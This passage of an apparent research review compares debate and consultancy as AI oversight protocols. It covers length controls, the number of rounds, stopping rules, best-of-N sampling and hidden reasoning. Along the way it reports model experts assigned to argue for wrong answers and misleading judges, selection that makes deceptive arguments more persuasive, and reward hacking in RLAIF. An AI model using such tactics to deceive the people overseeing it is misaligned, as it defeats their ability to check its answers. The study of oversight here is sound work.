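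GPT-4 left most of its quotation allowance unused, so raising the limit would not have helped. Repeats made up 35% of the material it quoted in debates and 26% in consultancies, compared with 3% and 2% for people. The judges complained that they could not reliably get new quotations from it.

### Counting quotations separately from prose

Matching total length assumes that a word of quotation and a word of argument are worth the same to the judge. Khan and colleagues tested something close to this assumption, with GPT-4-Turbo as both the experts and the judge. They ran debate and consultancy with experts who could only quote the story, only argue in their own words, or do both, as in the normal form.

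In both protocols, judges were least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. The team thinks this is because prose helps the expert with the wrong answer, who can invent a plausible story, while verified quotations tie both sides to the text. They kept arguments and quotations together for their other experiments because people find that format more natural to read and it is closer to how people use language models.

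If quotations help the judge more than the same amount of argument, two 900-word transcripts can differ greatly in value depending on how much of each is quotation. If a team matches total words but its consultants quote more than its debaters, as they did in the study with human experts, the judge gets more evidence from consultancy in the same number of words. A team could also accidentally give debate this advantage by encouraging debaters to quote more strongly than it encourages consultants.

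Michael and colleagues set separate limits on quotation and total text, which prevents the largest differences. Arguments can still fall short of these limits, so a study also needs to report how much text was quoted, not counting repeats.

This control is limited because character counts don't measure how informative a text is. One sentence may settle a question that ten others leave open. The ablation also changed the kind of text and possibly the amount, since experts who are only allowed to quote might write more or less than experts who can also argue. Quotation only works as a measure when there is a source text. In a dispute about mathematics, the equivalent might be a line of a proof that the judge can check, and in programming it might be the output of a test. Teams that move beyond reading comprehension will have to decide what counts as evidence before they can match it.

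### Removing length by regression

A team that could not control length in advance can try to remove its effect afterwards with statistics. The best-known method comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judge compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The chatbot's score is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. Developers could raise this score by making their chatbot's answers longer, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

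They first fit a model that predicts the judge's verdicts:

P(chatbot wins) = logistic[ (θ<sub>m</sub> − θ<sub>b</sub>) + φ · tanh(ΔL ÷ s) + (ψ<sub>m</sub> − ψ<sub>b</sub>) · γ<sub>x</sub> ]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Inside the brackets are three terms:

- The first is the difference in general quality between the chatbot *m* and the baseline *b*.
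- The second is the effect of length. ΔL is the length of the chatbot's answer minus that of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of this difference across the data. The tanh function flattens out for large values, so going from long to very long adds little. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdict depends on length.
- The third allows for the difficulty of each instruction *x*, which may affect the two models differently.

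They then set the length difference to zero, which removes the second term, and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions to get the length-controlled win rate.

The correction removed much of the effect of answer length. When the baseline model was told to be concise, its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% before the correction and 41.9% after. When it was told to be as detailed as possible, the rate was 64.3% before and 51.6% after. The correction also brought the ranking of models closer to the one from human votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for that improvement is modest (p = 0.07).

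The same idea carries over to debate. Let ΔL be the number of words that the correct debater wrote minus the number that the opponent wrote, and fit

P(judge is right) = logistic[ α + φ · tanh(ΔL ÷ s) ]

The constant α then determines the judge's accuracy when the two debaters' arguments are equally long. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and φ = 0.5, the judge is right 73% of the time when the lengths are equal and 80% of the time when the correct debater's length surplus is one standard deviation. The seven-point difference is associated with length.

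Whether a team should correct for length depends on why length helped. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. They had GPT-4 compare several kinds of answers with ordinary ones. Answers pasted three times over lost more than half the time, as did answers padded with broad but unrelated detail. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. If they are right, a correction that sets length to zero also removes some of the credit the longer answer earned for its information.

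In an oversight experiment, the extra text a judge reads may include the quotation that exposes a false answer. A team that wants to know whether an opponent helps the judge at a fixed length can reasonably remove the effect of the extra text, but a team choosing a protocol to use should not, because in practice the judge would have that evidence, though reading it would take more time.

Hu and colleagues propose comparing each answer only with a reference answer of similar length. They used this to study a training method that makes models both better liked and wordier. The method's measured benefit was smaller when the lengths matched, which suggests that length had inflated the original gain. Matching has an advantage over regression because the judge sees two answers of similar length, so nobody has to predict what the judge would have preferred if the lengths had matched.

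Regression also needs the lengths to overlap. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* estimates the effect of length from the variation within each model's answers, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that this works only if every model has produced both long and short answers. AlpacaEval does not check for this condition, which statisticians call positivity, so some of its corrected scores may be wrong. If every debate has 1,800 words and every consultancy 900, the condition fails completely, and no calculation can separate the effect of the protocol from that of length.

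Transcript length can also depend on difficulty, since judges who decide when to stop may continue longer on the questions they find hardest. Long transcripts would then go with low accuracy, and a regression would wrongly attribute the effect of difficulty to length. Adding a term for each question to the regression helps only if several judges have answered the same question.

Concessions cause a similar error. Language models sometimes concede when they have to defend a false answer, and may do so in a few words. The regression could then attribute the win to the winner's extra length instead of the concession. Dubois and colleagues guard against a deliberate version of this, in which a developer shortens the answers a model does badly on so that the correction discounts the poor results. They penalise large values of φ, which makes the formula attribute poor results to the model's quality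 before its length. A team studying debate could also remove conceded debates and report how many there were.

Varying length on purpose removes most of these difficulties. The team can run debate and consultancy at several total lengths, such as 450, 900 and 1,800 words, and randomly assign questions to each length. Both protocols then cover the same lengths, and length no longer depends on how hard a question is or how well an expert is doing. The results would also show whether debate's lead grows or shrinks as the judge reads more, which a single matched length cannot show.

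## Setting the number of rounds

Adding rounds usually lengthens the transcript, but it also changes what the participants can do. In debate, another round lets the experts answer each other, while in consultancy it lets the judge ask a question and read the reply. The same number of rounds therefore gives the judge different kinds of help in the two protocols.

Experimenters can use the same number of rounds for both protocols, let the judge decide when to stop, or use the number that works best for each protocol. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. fixed the number at three, while Michael et al. let the judge decide. None of the three teams tuned the number for each protocol.

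### What a round gives each protocol

Khan and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously, so debaters could not criticise each other until round two or answer those criticisms until round three. In consultancy, the judge must hear an argument before questioning it, so a single round leaves no room for a question. The table gives the resulting totals under the team's word limits.

| Rounds | Speeches in debate | Debate speeches that can answer the opponent | Speeches in consultancy | Judge's questions that get a reply | Cap on expert words, either protocol |
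|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 300 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 600 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 900 |
| 6 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1,800 |

With one round, this form of debate is the same as double consultancy, since neither expert has seen the other's argument. One-round consultancy is a single argument that the judge cannot probe.

In consultancy, the judge has to test the consultant's claims by asking questions, because there is no opponent to challenge them. In feedback sessions, the judges who worked with Michael and colleagues collected advice on questioning a consultant. They suggested asking for the lines around a quotation, for passages from parts of the story the consultant had not mentioned, and for evidence against the other answer. Each request takes a round, and a dishonest consultant can reply that the story contains no such text. Consultancy may therefore need more rounds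 than debate, where an opponent can quote the missing passage without being asked.

Debaters who know the number of rounds know when nobody can answer them any longer. Michael and colleagues argue that debates should have no set length, so that a debater always has to expect another reply and has less reason to lie. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had tested debates of one and two turns on the same reading-comprehension dataset and found no significant benefit for human judges. Michael and colleagues offer the fixed length as one explanation. But the two sets of experiments also differed in other ways. Parrish's judges could skim the story for 90 seconds and could not question the debaters, so the comparison does not show that length made the difference.

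### Six rounds, three rounds and one

Khan and colleagues tested the number of rounds by running debate and consultancy for up to six rounds on 400 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the expert and models as judges. Model judges did best on debates after one or two rounds. The strongest judge, GPT-4-Turbo, stayed accurate as the debates went on, but the accuracy of a weaker one, GPT-3.5-Turbo, fell significantly after the second round. In consultancy, accuracy rose with more rounds.

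The team suspects that a model judge believes the consultant too readily at first and becomes more skeptical as the questions continue. Consultants became less persuasive over time whether their answer was right or wrong. For overall accuracy to rise, persuasiveness must have fallen more for those defending wrong answers.

Fixing the number of rounds at three therefore affects the protocols differently. With a strong judge, debate loses little accuracy by running for three rounds instead of one, while consultancy would still improve with more rounds, which tends to widen debate's lead. With a weak judge, neither protocol is at its best number of rounds, and the effect on the gap depends on which loses more. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't list them, so the losses are hard to quantify.

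The team chose three rounds because that was the fewest that gave the debaters what the team considered a reasonable amount of interaction, with criticism in the second round and a defence in the third. Three rounds also let a human judge intervene twice. The team also wanted to avoid judges' habit of ending debates too early, which Michael and colleagues had seen in their own study. Peak accuracy had little to do with the choice.

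These are sensible reasons for an experiment with people, but the team never varied the number of rounds with human judges. The nearest evidence is their survey of annotators, in which 7 of 16 respondents said more than three rounds would be useful and none said they usually decided after the first. People may be able to use later rounds that confuse a model.

The six-round test also doesn't separate the effect of rounds from the effect of length. If the usual word limits applied, a six-round transcript could run to 1,800 words and a one-round transcript to 300, so weak judges may have struggled with the extra text rather than the extra rebuttals. A team could separate the two by keeping the transcript at 900 words and dividing it into one round of 450-word speeches, three rounds of 150-word speeches or six rounds of 75-word speeches. A 75-word speech would barely have room for one quotation.

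Khan and colleagues give two explanations for why debate did not improve with more rounds. Weak judges may be unable to reason well over a longer exchange, or the debater with the wrong answer may become more persuasive in later rounds because its opponent picks poor quotations. Another result in the same paper counts against the second explanation, at least for the strongest judge. When GPT-4-Turbo rated candidate arguments in the best-of-16 procedure, its ratings fell from round to round for the wrong answer and rose for the right one. GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge whose accuracy held up, so the two results are compatible if weaker judges cannot follow exchanges that a stronger one can. In that case, the best number of rounds depends on the judge, and a number chosen for one judge may be unfair with another.

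The debaters did not always use later rounds well either. The team read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the debater with the right answer often repeated earlier quotations instead of offering new ones. In 26% of these debates, that debater also failed to respond properly to the opponent.

Kenton and colleagues cut both debate and consultancy from three rounds to one across their range of tasks and found no significant effect. They describe this as consistent with Khan's result. That is true for debate, but Khan's consultancies improved with more rounds, while Kenton's did not improve measurably. The two studies used different models as consultants and judges, and most of Kenton's tasks hid nothing from the judge. A judge who already has all the information has less to learn from questioning an expert.

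The study may also be too small to detect a benefit of two or three points from rebuttal. With 128 questions per task, accuracy of about 75% and independent conditions, chance alone could shift the difference in accuracy between conditions by about 11 points either way on one task, and by about six points on the three hidden-article tasks combined. Reusing the same questions in both conditions would probably narrow these margins, but might still leave them too wide to detect such a small benefit.

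Kenton's team suggest that Khan's debates may not have improved because QuALITY questions can be settled in the opening round, leaving nothing to gain from pointing out an opponent's mistakes. But Kenton's team also found no improvement in mathematics, logic and science, so an explanation specific to QuALITY cannot fully account for the result. The judge's errors seem to be part of the reason. The team read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, 12 of them on a test of logical reasoning. In 11 of those 12, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. Another round of rebuttal would not help a judge who cannot use the rebuttals already in the transcript.

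These results come from models that had not been trained to debate. Kenton and colleagues regard the null result as a mildly negative sign for debate, but add that training might teach models to use later rounds better. Elasky and colleagues found in their 2026 experiments that removing rebuttals barely changed verdicts, but they make no claim about training.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's judgements supply the reward. It compared training with one speech, with a speech and a reply, and with a speech, a reply and a rebuttal. When the researchers weakened the judge, each added speech made its verdicts more stable during training, and the trained model's accuracy on held-out problems also rose with each one. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a model nearly as accurate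 as training with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

Khan's weak judge got worse with more rounds, while this judge improved. Training is one possible reason, but the studies also tested different ranges of rounds, since three speeches make only one and a half rounds by the usual count. The researchers call the improvement a tentative sign that extra turns help. In the rebuttal, though, the first speaker turned to bold text, capital letters and accusations against the opponent.

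### Who speaks first

Studies with the same number of rounds can allow different amounts of rebuttal, depending on speaking order. When debaters speak in turn, the second speaker can answer the first immediately, so even a one-round debate includes a rebuttal, but only from one side. After three rounds, simultaneous debate leaves both debaters' last speeches unanswered, while sequential debate leaves only the second speaker's.

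Michael and colleagues had debaters give their opening statements simultaneously and then take turns. Simultaneous openings prevented either debater from setting the terms of the discussion by speaking first, and kept a dishonest debater from building a story around the honest one's argument. Taking turns made the exchange easier for the judge to follow. The judge saw each pair of speeches only once both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write, which could have given them away.

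Kenton and colleagues compared simultaneous with sequential speaking and found no significant difference in judge accuracy. They had thought the second speaker might benefit from answering the first speaker's final argument, but concluded that this advantage was unimportant. They ran the comparison without best-of-N sampling, which their main experiments used.

Average accuracy is a weak test for a second-speaker advantage, however. If the correct debater speaks second in half of the debates, the advantage raises accuracy in those debates and lowers it in the rest. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time when the correct debater speaks second and 70% when the correct debater speaks first. Average accuracy is then 75%, which could easily match that of simultaneous debate. A study that uses sequential speaking should therefore balance the order and report accuracy separately for each position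 of the correct debater.

### Letting the judge decide when to stop

Michael and colleagues let judges end a session when they chose, with a small score penalty for each extra round, so a session's length partly reflects how well it was going. The table gives the average length of each kind of session. The number of rounds determines the number of speeches.

| Sessions with human judges | Average rounds | Standard deviation | Average expert speeches | Judge accuracy |
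|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 2.7 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 4.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 74% |
| GPT-4 debate | 3.8 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 78% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 80% |

Human debates took 68% as many rounds as human consultancies, and significantly fewer than every other kind of session (p < 0.0001). But they contained more speeches than human consultancies and nearly as much expert text. How much effort debate saves the judge therefore depends on whether that effort grows with the number of rounds or with the amount of reading.

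Longer sessions did not lead to better verdicts here. Judges continued longest with GPT-4, which often failed to supply new quotations when asked, and with human consultants, who hid evidence more skilfully. In both cases, judges added rounds because the expert was unhelpful. A fixed limit of three rounds would have shortened many of these sessions but few human debates. Consultancy would probably have scored lower under such a limit, but nobody tested this.

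The judges also made mistakes by stopping too soon. Of the cases they judged wrongly, they had given their verdict after a single round in 6 of 24 debates (25%) and 2 of 25 consultancies (8%). Stopping after one round is a serious failing in a debate, because neither debater has yet had the chance to expose a lie. But the counts are small, and a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

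The error analysis covers only mistaken verdicts, so it is hard to tell how much stopping early contributed to the errors. If judges ended 20 of the 154 debates after one round, the 6 mistakes among them would be an error rate of 30%, compared with 13% for the longer debates. If they ended 40, the rate would be 15%, about the same as for the longer debates, and stopping early would have saved effort without reducing accuracy. A study that lets judges stop early should publish the number of correct and incorrect verdicts after each round.

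Michael and colleagues propose making judges wait at least one more round after the first. They propose the same after a judge switches sides, since another 8% of the debates that judges got wrong ended immediately after a switch. They also suggest rewarding correct verdicts more.

If a compulsory second round had corrected all six early mistakes, debate accuracy would have risen from 84% to 88%. Correcting the two sudden switches as well would have raised it to about 90%. The same rules could have raised consultancy accuracy from 74% to at most 77%. The real gains would probably be smaller, because some judges would have kept their wrong answer and others might have abandoned a right one. In 38% of the mistaken debates, the judge had missed a clear argument already in the transcript, and extra rounds would not reliably fix that.

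Letting the debaters decide worked no better. In early trials without a judge, the debaters continued until both agreed to stop. They often stopped too early, apparently because the honest debater knew the story and overestimated how convincing the argument would be to someone who did not.

A team could instead stop the session once the judge's stated confidence reaches a set level, but the same level may correspond to different accuracy in different protocols. Below 90% confidence, Michael's judges were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Stopping every session at 80% confidence would therefore tend to leave judges less accurate in consultancies than in debates. Model judges' confidence is also unreliable, since Khan and colleagues found them overconfident under every protocol.

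Research on cooperative debate, in which several models discuss a question to reach a shared answer with no weaker judge to convince, includes related proposals. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a model scores how closely the participants agree after each round, and a statistical test ends the discussion once the scores cross a threshold. The user sets the thresholds by choosing acceptable rates for two kinds of error. Oversight debaters defend opposing answers and have no reason to converge, so a similar rule would have to track the judge's confidence, which researchers would first have to check on questions with known answers.

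A judge who also controls the length of a session must know when to stop as well as which side is right. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) tests these skills separately in a trained model that moderates cooperative debates. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning, the full system reached 72.0% accuracy. Accuracy was 62.0% when the moderator only gave the final answer, after a fixed three rounds. When it only decided when to stop, accuracy was between 66.2% and 66.8%, depending on how the system then chose an answer. An oversight experiment could also separate the skills by having one judge end the session and another give a verdict from the finished transcript.

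### Tuning each protocol separately

Running each protocol at its own best number of rounds avoids the unfairness of using the same number for all. Researchers try several numbers on pilot questions, pick the best for each protocol, and then compare the protocols on new questions. Based on Khan's results, debate would get one or two rounds and consultancy more than three, at least with model judges.

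The final comparison needs new questions because the best result in a pilot is partly luck. With 400 questions and an accuracy of about 75%, the standard error is roughly 2.2 percentage points. If six settings were equally good and their results independent, the best one would score about 2.7 points above its true accuracy on average. Testing every setting on the same questions reduces this inflation but does not remove it. Each protocol also needs the same number of settings to choose from, since trying six for debate and two for consultancy would give debate more chances of a lucky result.

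*When Order Matters* (2026) used a pilot to choose the number of rounds for cooperative debates among three models. The pilot had 50 randomly sampled questions from GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Most of the gain in accuracy came between the first and fourth rounds, so the researchers chose four. A sample of 50 questions can reveal a large early improvement like this one, but it is too small to show whether four rounds are slightly better than three or five.

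*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) used a method that takes less compute, scoring the same discussions after each of up to 14 rounds. Accuracy was close to its peak from round two to round five, and the uncertainty intervals for the differences between round three and rounds two, four and five all included zero. The researchers therefore treat three rounds as a reasonable early stopping point but do not claim it is uniquely best.

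To use this method, an oversight study would record the judge's verdict after every round without showing it to the experts. It works best when the experts do not know how long the session will last. Otherwise, they may save evidence for later, and the first round of a six-round debate may differ from a one-round debate.

Accuracy can also peak and then decline. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models debated whether a chatbot's response was unsafe. The table shows how well their verdicts agreed with the benchmark's labels, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

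| Debate rounds | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 |
| 1 | 0.696 |
| 2 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 0.733 |
| 4 | 0.726 |
| 5 | 0.722 |

Most of the gain came from the first round, and accuracy differed little between two and five rounds. When the differences are this small, choosing the fewest rounds whose accuracy is within the margin of error of the best is safer than choosing the number with the highest measured accuracy.

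Tuning the number of rounds for each protocol shows how well each can do, but the protocols then use different amounts of resources. Under Khan's word limits, two rounds of debate give the judge up to 600 words of argument. Six rounds of consultancy give up to 1,800 words, and the judge also has to write five questions. If consultancy performed as well as debate under those conditions, it would have used three times as much expert text.

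## Best-of-N sampling and hidden reasoning by the experts

Transcripts show whether two protocols had the same number of rounds and the same amount of text, but not how many drafts an expert discarded or how long a model reasoned before it wrote. Extra drafts and longer reasoning both use the experts' compute and can make the experts more persuasive, which affects the judge's accuracy differently in debate and in consultancy.

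### How best-of-N and critique-and-refinement work

Best-of-N replaces an expert's single attempt at a speech with the most persuasive of N attempts. In the version that Khan and colleagues used, each speech takes four steps:

1. The expert writes N drafts, each with its own hidden reasoning. A higher temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's outputs vary, makes the drafts differ more.
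2. Software removes the hidden reasoning and checks each quotation against the story.
3. A scoring model that has not read the story sees the transcript so far, with one draft added and a fixed line standing in for the opponent's speech: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." It then predicts which answer is correct. The draft's score is the log probability that the model gives to the expert's answer.
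4. The draft with the highest score goes into the transcript, and the judge never sees the others.

The team illustrates the scoring with two drafts about Gorb, the man who poses as an alien to get a job. The drafts scored −0.00015 and −0.048, or probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%. Both looked almost certain to win against an opponent with no argument, so the choice between them depended on a difference of less than five percentage points.

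Critique-and-refinement improves a draft instead of replacing it. A critic model that has read the story writes several critiques of the draft, and a scoring model picks the one that would help the expert most. The expert then rewrites the argument using that critique. This method can be combined with best-of-N sampling. The team compared best-of-16 with best-of-4 plus eight critiques, which uses four drafts, eight critiques and four rewrites.

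In either case, the judge reads only the finished argument, so a debate transcript of at most 900 words could take 288 candidates to produce.

Researchers also use these methods as an easier substitute for training. Reinforcement learning would change a model's weights so that the judge accepts its arguments more often. Best-of-N leaves the weights alone and selects for the same quality, more strongly as N increases. Khan's team withheld the story from the scoring model so that it had only the information the judge has. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on 1,063 arguments from winning human debaters. This improved GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model they could fine-tune, but it still ranked below Claude 2.0, an older Anthropic model. The team attributes this partly to a short context window, which forced them to cut most of each story.

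Best-of-N sampling, used as a stand-in for training, can only select from what the model already writes. If a misleading tactic appears in 1% of an expert's drafts, only about 15% of sets of 16 drafts will contain it. Training could make the same tactic common, so a protocol that works against best-of-16 sampling may still fail against a trained expert.

### Why persuasion helps debate and hurts consultancy

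With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, accuracy rose with N in debate and fell with N in consultancy. Khan and colleagues plot both trends but state the model judges' accuracy only for best-of-16, where debate led by 22 points. The lead must be smaller when each expert writes only one draft, so using the same N for both protocols doesn't make the comparison neutral.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Let *w*<sub>C</sub> be the share of consultancies in which the judge believes a consultant with the correct answer, and *w*<sub>I</sub> the share in which the judge believes one with the incorrect answer. With half of the consultants on each side,

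accuracy = ½ + ½ (*w*<sub>C</sub> − *w*<sub>I</sub>)

Consultancy's accuracy of 54% at best-of-16 means that the judge believed consultants with the right answer only eight percentage points more often than those with the wrong one. If selection made every consultant convince the judge every time, accuracy would fall to 50%. Less persuasive consultants also limit accuracy. It cannot exceed 75% when consultants convince the judge 75% of the time on average, or 60% when they do so 90% of the time.

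Debate has no such ceiling. When two copies of a model argue against each other, exactly one wins each debate, however persuasive both are. Accuracy is the share of debates that the correct side wins, so it rises or falls depending on which side selection helps more.

Khan and colleagues found that selection helped the correct side more in debate and the incorrect side more in consultancy. They suggest that their experts already argued well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, because developers had trained them on human ratings to be honest, so the consultant with the wrong answer had more room to improve. Consistent with this, the scoring model's ratings varied more among the 16 drafts for the wrong answer than among those for the right one, so discarding weak drafts made a bigger difference for the wrong answer.

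That spread appeared in debates, though, where selection still favored the truth overall. Quotations may explain this, since debaters that used best-of-N or critique-and-refinement quoted more passages that matched the story. Better quotations also help a dishonest consultant, but a consultancy has no opponent to quote the passages the consultant left out. The team did not test this explanation separately.

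The team never varied N by itself with human judges. In their pilots, debate beat consultancy even when GPT-4 experts used no sampling or critiques, but those experts had no word limit, so the debate transcripts were probably longer. Another experiment, with 519 judgements on 32 questions, used weaker models as experts. People were misled less often by the consultants, but they also judged the debates correctly less often. The model judges showed the same pattern. However, that experiment changed both the expert model and the amount of sampling.

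### How much each extra draft adds

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 versions of their debaters, which provides some evidence of how N affects persuasion. The table shows how often a debater with more drafts beat a copy of the same model with fewer. GPT-4-Turbo both scored the drafts and judged the debates, so the drafts were selected to appeal to the judge.

| Expert model | Drafts compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
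|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16 against 1 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 4 against 1 | 59.9% | 58.5% | 54.9% |
| Claude 2.1 | 16 against 4 | 55.6% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 4 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 8 | 50.4% | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 32 against 16 | 49.5% | 49.1% | 50.3% |

Each match covered 291 questions, with the debaters swapping sides, so chance could move a win rate by about four points, and GPT-4-Turbo's matches could all have been even. The team says the gains level off after 16 drafts, but these matches suggest that the strongest model, which gained much less than the weaker ones, had gained most of what it could by eight.

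Best-of-N sampling should bring smaller gains as N grows. If the scores of an expert's drafts followed a bell curve, the best of four would score about 1.0 standard deviations above the average draft, the best of 16 about 1.8 and the best of 32 about 2.1. Going from 16 to 32 drafts would therefore double the compute but add only about 0.3 standard deviations.

Temperature varied with the number of drafts, which makes both ends of the curve harder to interpret. Debaters used a temperature of 0.4 for a single draft, 0.8 for two to 16 drafts and 1.0 for 32. The team suspects that 1.0 made the drafts too varied, which could account for some of the plateau. Going from one draft to four also doubled the temperature, so part of the gain credited to selection there may come from the change in writing style.

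### The choice of scoring model

Best-of-N selects the argument that the scoring model rates most persuasive, but the judge may rate arguments differently. When Khan and colleagues replaced the scoring model with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to act as an assistant, accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo as judge was lower and increased less clearly with the debaters' skill. When GPT-4-Turbo selected the arguments, accuracy still increased with debater skill if Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge.

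This also affects the team's comparison of best-of-16 with best-of-4 and eight critiques, which use equal numbers of calls to the expert and the critic, and 16 scoring calls each. They conclude that the combined method is competitive but less effective than best-of-N alone. The two methods never debated each other using the same expert model, so the conclusion rests on ratings from the whole tournament. The table gives their final places among the 20 debaters.

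| Debater | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4 with eight critiques | 8th | 5th | 4th |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-16 | 4th | 7th | 8th |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 with eight critiques | 7th | 6th | 5th |

When GPT-4-Turbo was the expert, best-of-16 came out ahead with every judge, but when Claude 2.1 was the expert, it came out ahead only if the judge was also the scoring model. Best-of-N depends more on the scoring model's preferences than critique-and-refinement does, so a comparison that uses the same model to score and to judge is likely to overstate how well best-of-N works.

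With critique-and-refinement, an expert defending a false answer may receive criticism it cannot answer, and it then concedes more often. A concession gives the judge the right answer, so accuracy rises even though the protocol has not helped the judge weigh the arguments. Small changes to the consultant's prompt could affect another 2–3% of all questions. Experts on the wrong side were also more likely to mention the critique in their arguments, which could reveal which side they were on, so the team rejected any draft that mentioned it. For these reasons, the team tuned its prompts to make experts win more often, not to make judges more accurate.

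With human judges, the model that scores candidate arguments can never match the judge. The two weak experts in the human experiment were Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16. Model judges had rated Claude 139 Elo points higher, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 69% in debates between the two, yet human judges were about equally accurate with either expert. A value of N that strongly affects a model judge may therefore have little effect on people.

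### Unequal sampling in published comparisons

In one of the pilots with human judges, consultants used best-of-16, while debaters used best-of-4 with six critiques. Debate outperformed consultancy in this experiment, which covered 16 questions and 241 judgements.

The pilot used a similar number of calls per speech, 16 for a consultant and 14 for a debater, but over three rounds a debate used 84 calls and a consultancy 48. The effect on the result depends on which method both sides would have used in a matched experiment. If the debaters had also used best-of-16, they would probably have been more persuasive and debate's accuracy higher, so the pilot understates debate's lead. If the consultants had instead used the debaters' weaker method, they would probably have misled fewer judges, which means the pilot overstates the lead. The main experiment avoided this problem by giving every expert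 best-of-16.

Kenton and colleagues also used best-of-N, but in a different form.

| Feature | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts for each speech | 16 in the main experiment | 4 |
| Scoring model | GPT-4-Turbo, also the main judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro, also the debater |
| What each draft competes with | A fixed line from an imaginary opponent | The other three drafts |
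| Scoring calls for each speech | 16 | 1 |
| Experts that use it | Debaters and consultants | Debaters |

Kenton's team had no access to log probabilities for their debater model. They also thought it more principled to compare real arguments with each other than with a dummy line. They chose the debater model as scorer because they expected it to be the best judge of persuasiveness. The scorer therefore differed from the three weaker judges, which matters if selection works best when scorer and judge match.

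The paper describes best-of-4 sampling only for debaters. Its appendix bases the scoring instructions on the prompts for judging a debate and contains no equivalent for consultancy. By this description, a three-round debate used 24 drafts and a consultancy used three, so debate had eight times as many drafts but only twice as many speeches.

The team also ran the debates with a single draft for each speech. Judge accuracy did not fall substantially, and they found no consistent benefit from best-of-4, so the extra drafts do not explain why debate beat consultancy in that study. Nobody tested best-of-4 on the consultants. If they had become better at defending wrong answers, as Khan's did, debate's lead would have been larger.

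The debaters with best-of-4 earned higher Elo ratings, at least in a test with opening arguments only. Kenton and colleagues regard the lack of a gain in accuracy as a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, since best-of-N is meant to imitate training. This is weak evidence because four drafts apply little pressure to a strong model. GPT-4-Turbo's tournament results suggest the same, since 16 drafts beat four only 53% of the time. As with the number of rounds, the study could also have missed an accuracy gain of a few points.

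### Hidden reasoning

Even when experts write only one draft of each speech, they can use very different amounts of compute, because most of them reason in private before they write. Khan and colleagues tested prompts against each other on 291 questions and found that telling debaters to think first made them considerably more persuasive. For GPT-4-Turbo, this helped more than any other prompt change.

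In one debate from Kenton's study, about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct, the debater for the false answer wrote about 110 words of private planning for an argument of about 80 words. With best-of-4 sampling, a debater writing at this length would produce about 760 words for every 80 that the judge reads.

Hidden reasoning can also differ in content. Khan's team prompted debaters to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument in the second round, and the criticisms of their own argument in the third. It prompted consultants to restate their position and remind themselves not to concede. The team found that debaters without such instructions tended to repeat themselves. Even if consultants get as many hidden words as debaters, some of debate's advantage may therefore come from better instructions for thinking.

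Newer models add much more hidden reasoning to the count. Developers now train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before they answer, without being prompted, and this private text can be many times longer than the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which Elasky and colleagues used as experts in 2026, belong to this generation.

Elasky's team controlled for compute on the programming problems by running a second independent consultant, but did not fix the number of tokens each expert could spend on reasoning. The number of experts is a good measure of compute only if a critic and a consultant reason for about the same length. The critic also decided whether it agreed with the proposed answer before the speeches began, a step that consultancy lacks.

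The team did meet one limit on output, the maximum length that each model's provider allows. When a model repeatedly exceeded it, they dropped the question, which removed less than 5% of any dataset. They then compared protocols only on questions that every protocol had completed, a step worth copying. Providers commonly count hidden reasoning towards the output limit, so the dropped questions are probably among those that need the most thought. If debate loses its hardest questions and consultancy keeps them, debate will look better than it is.

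Experimenters usually have two ways to try to equalize hidden reasoning. Many providers offer an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, and some let the user cap the number of reasoning tokens. Two experts on the same effort setting may still use different numbers of tokens because one has to defend a false answer or reply to an opponent. A cap affects only the experts that reach it, and a model that runs out of tokens in the middle of its reasoning may write a worse argument or none at all.

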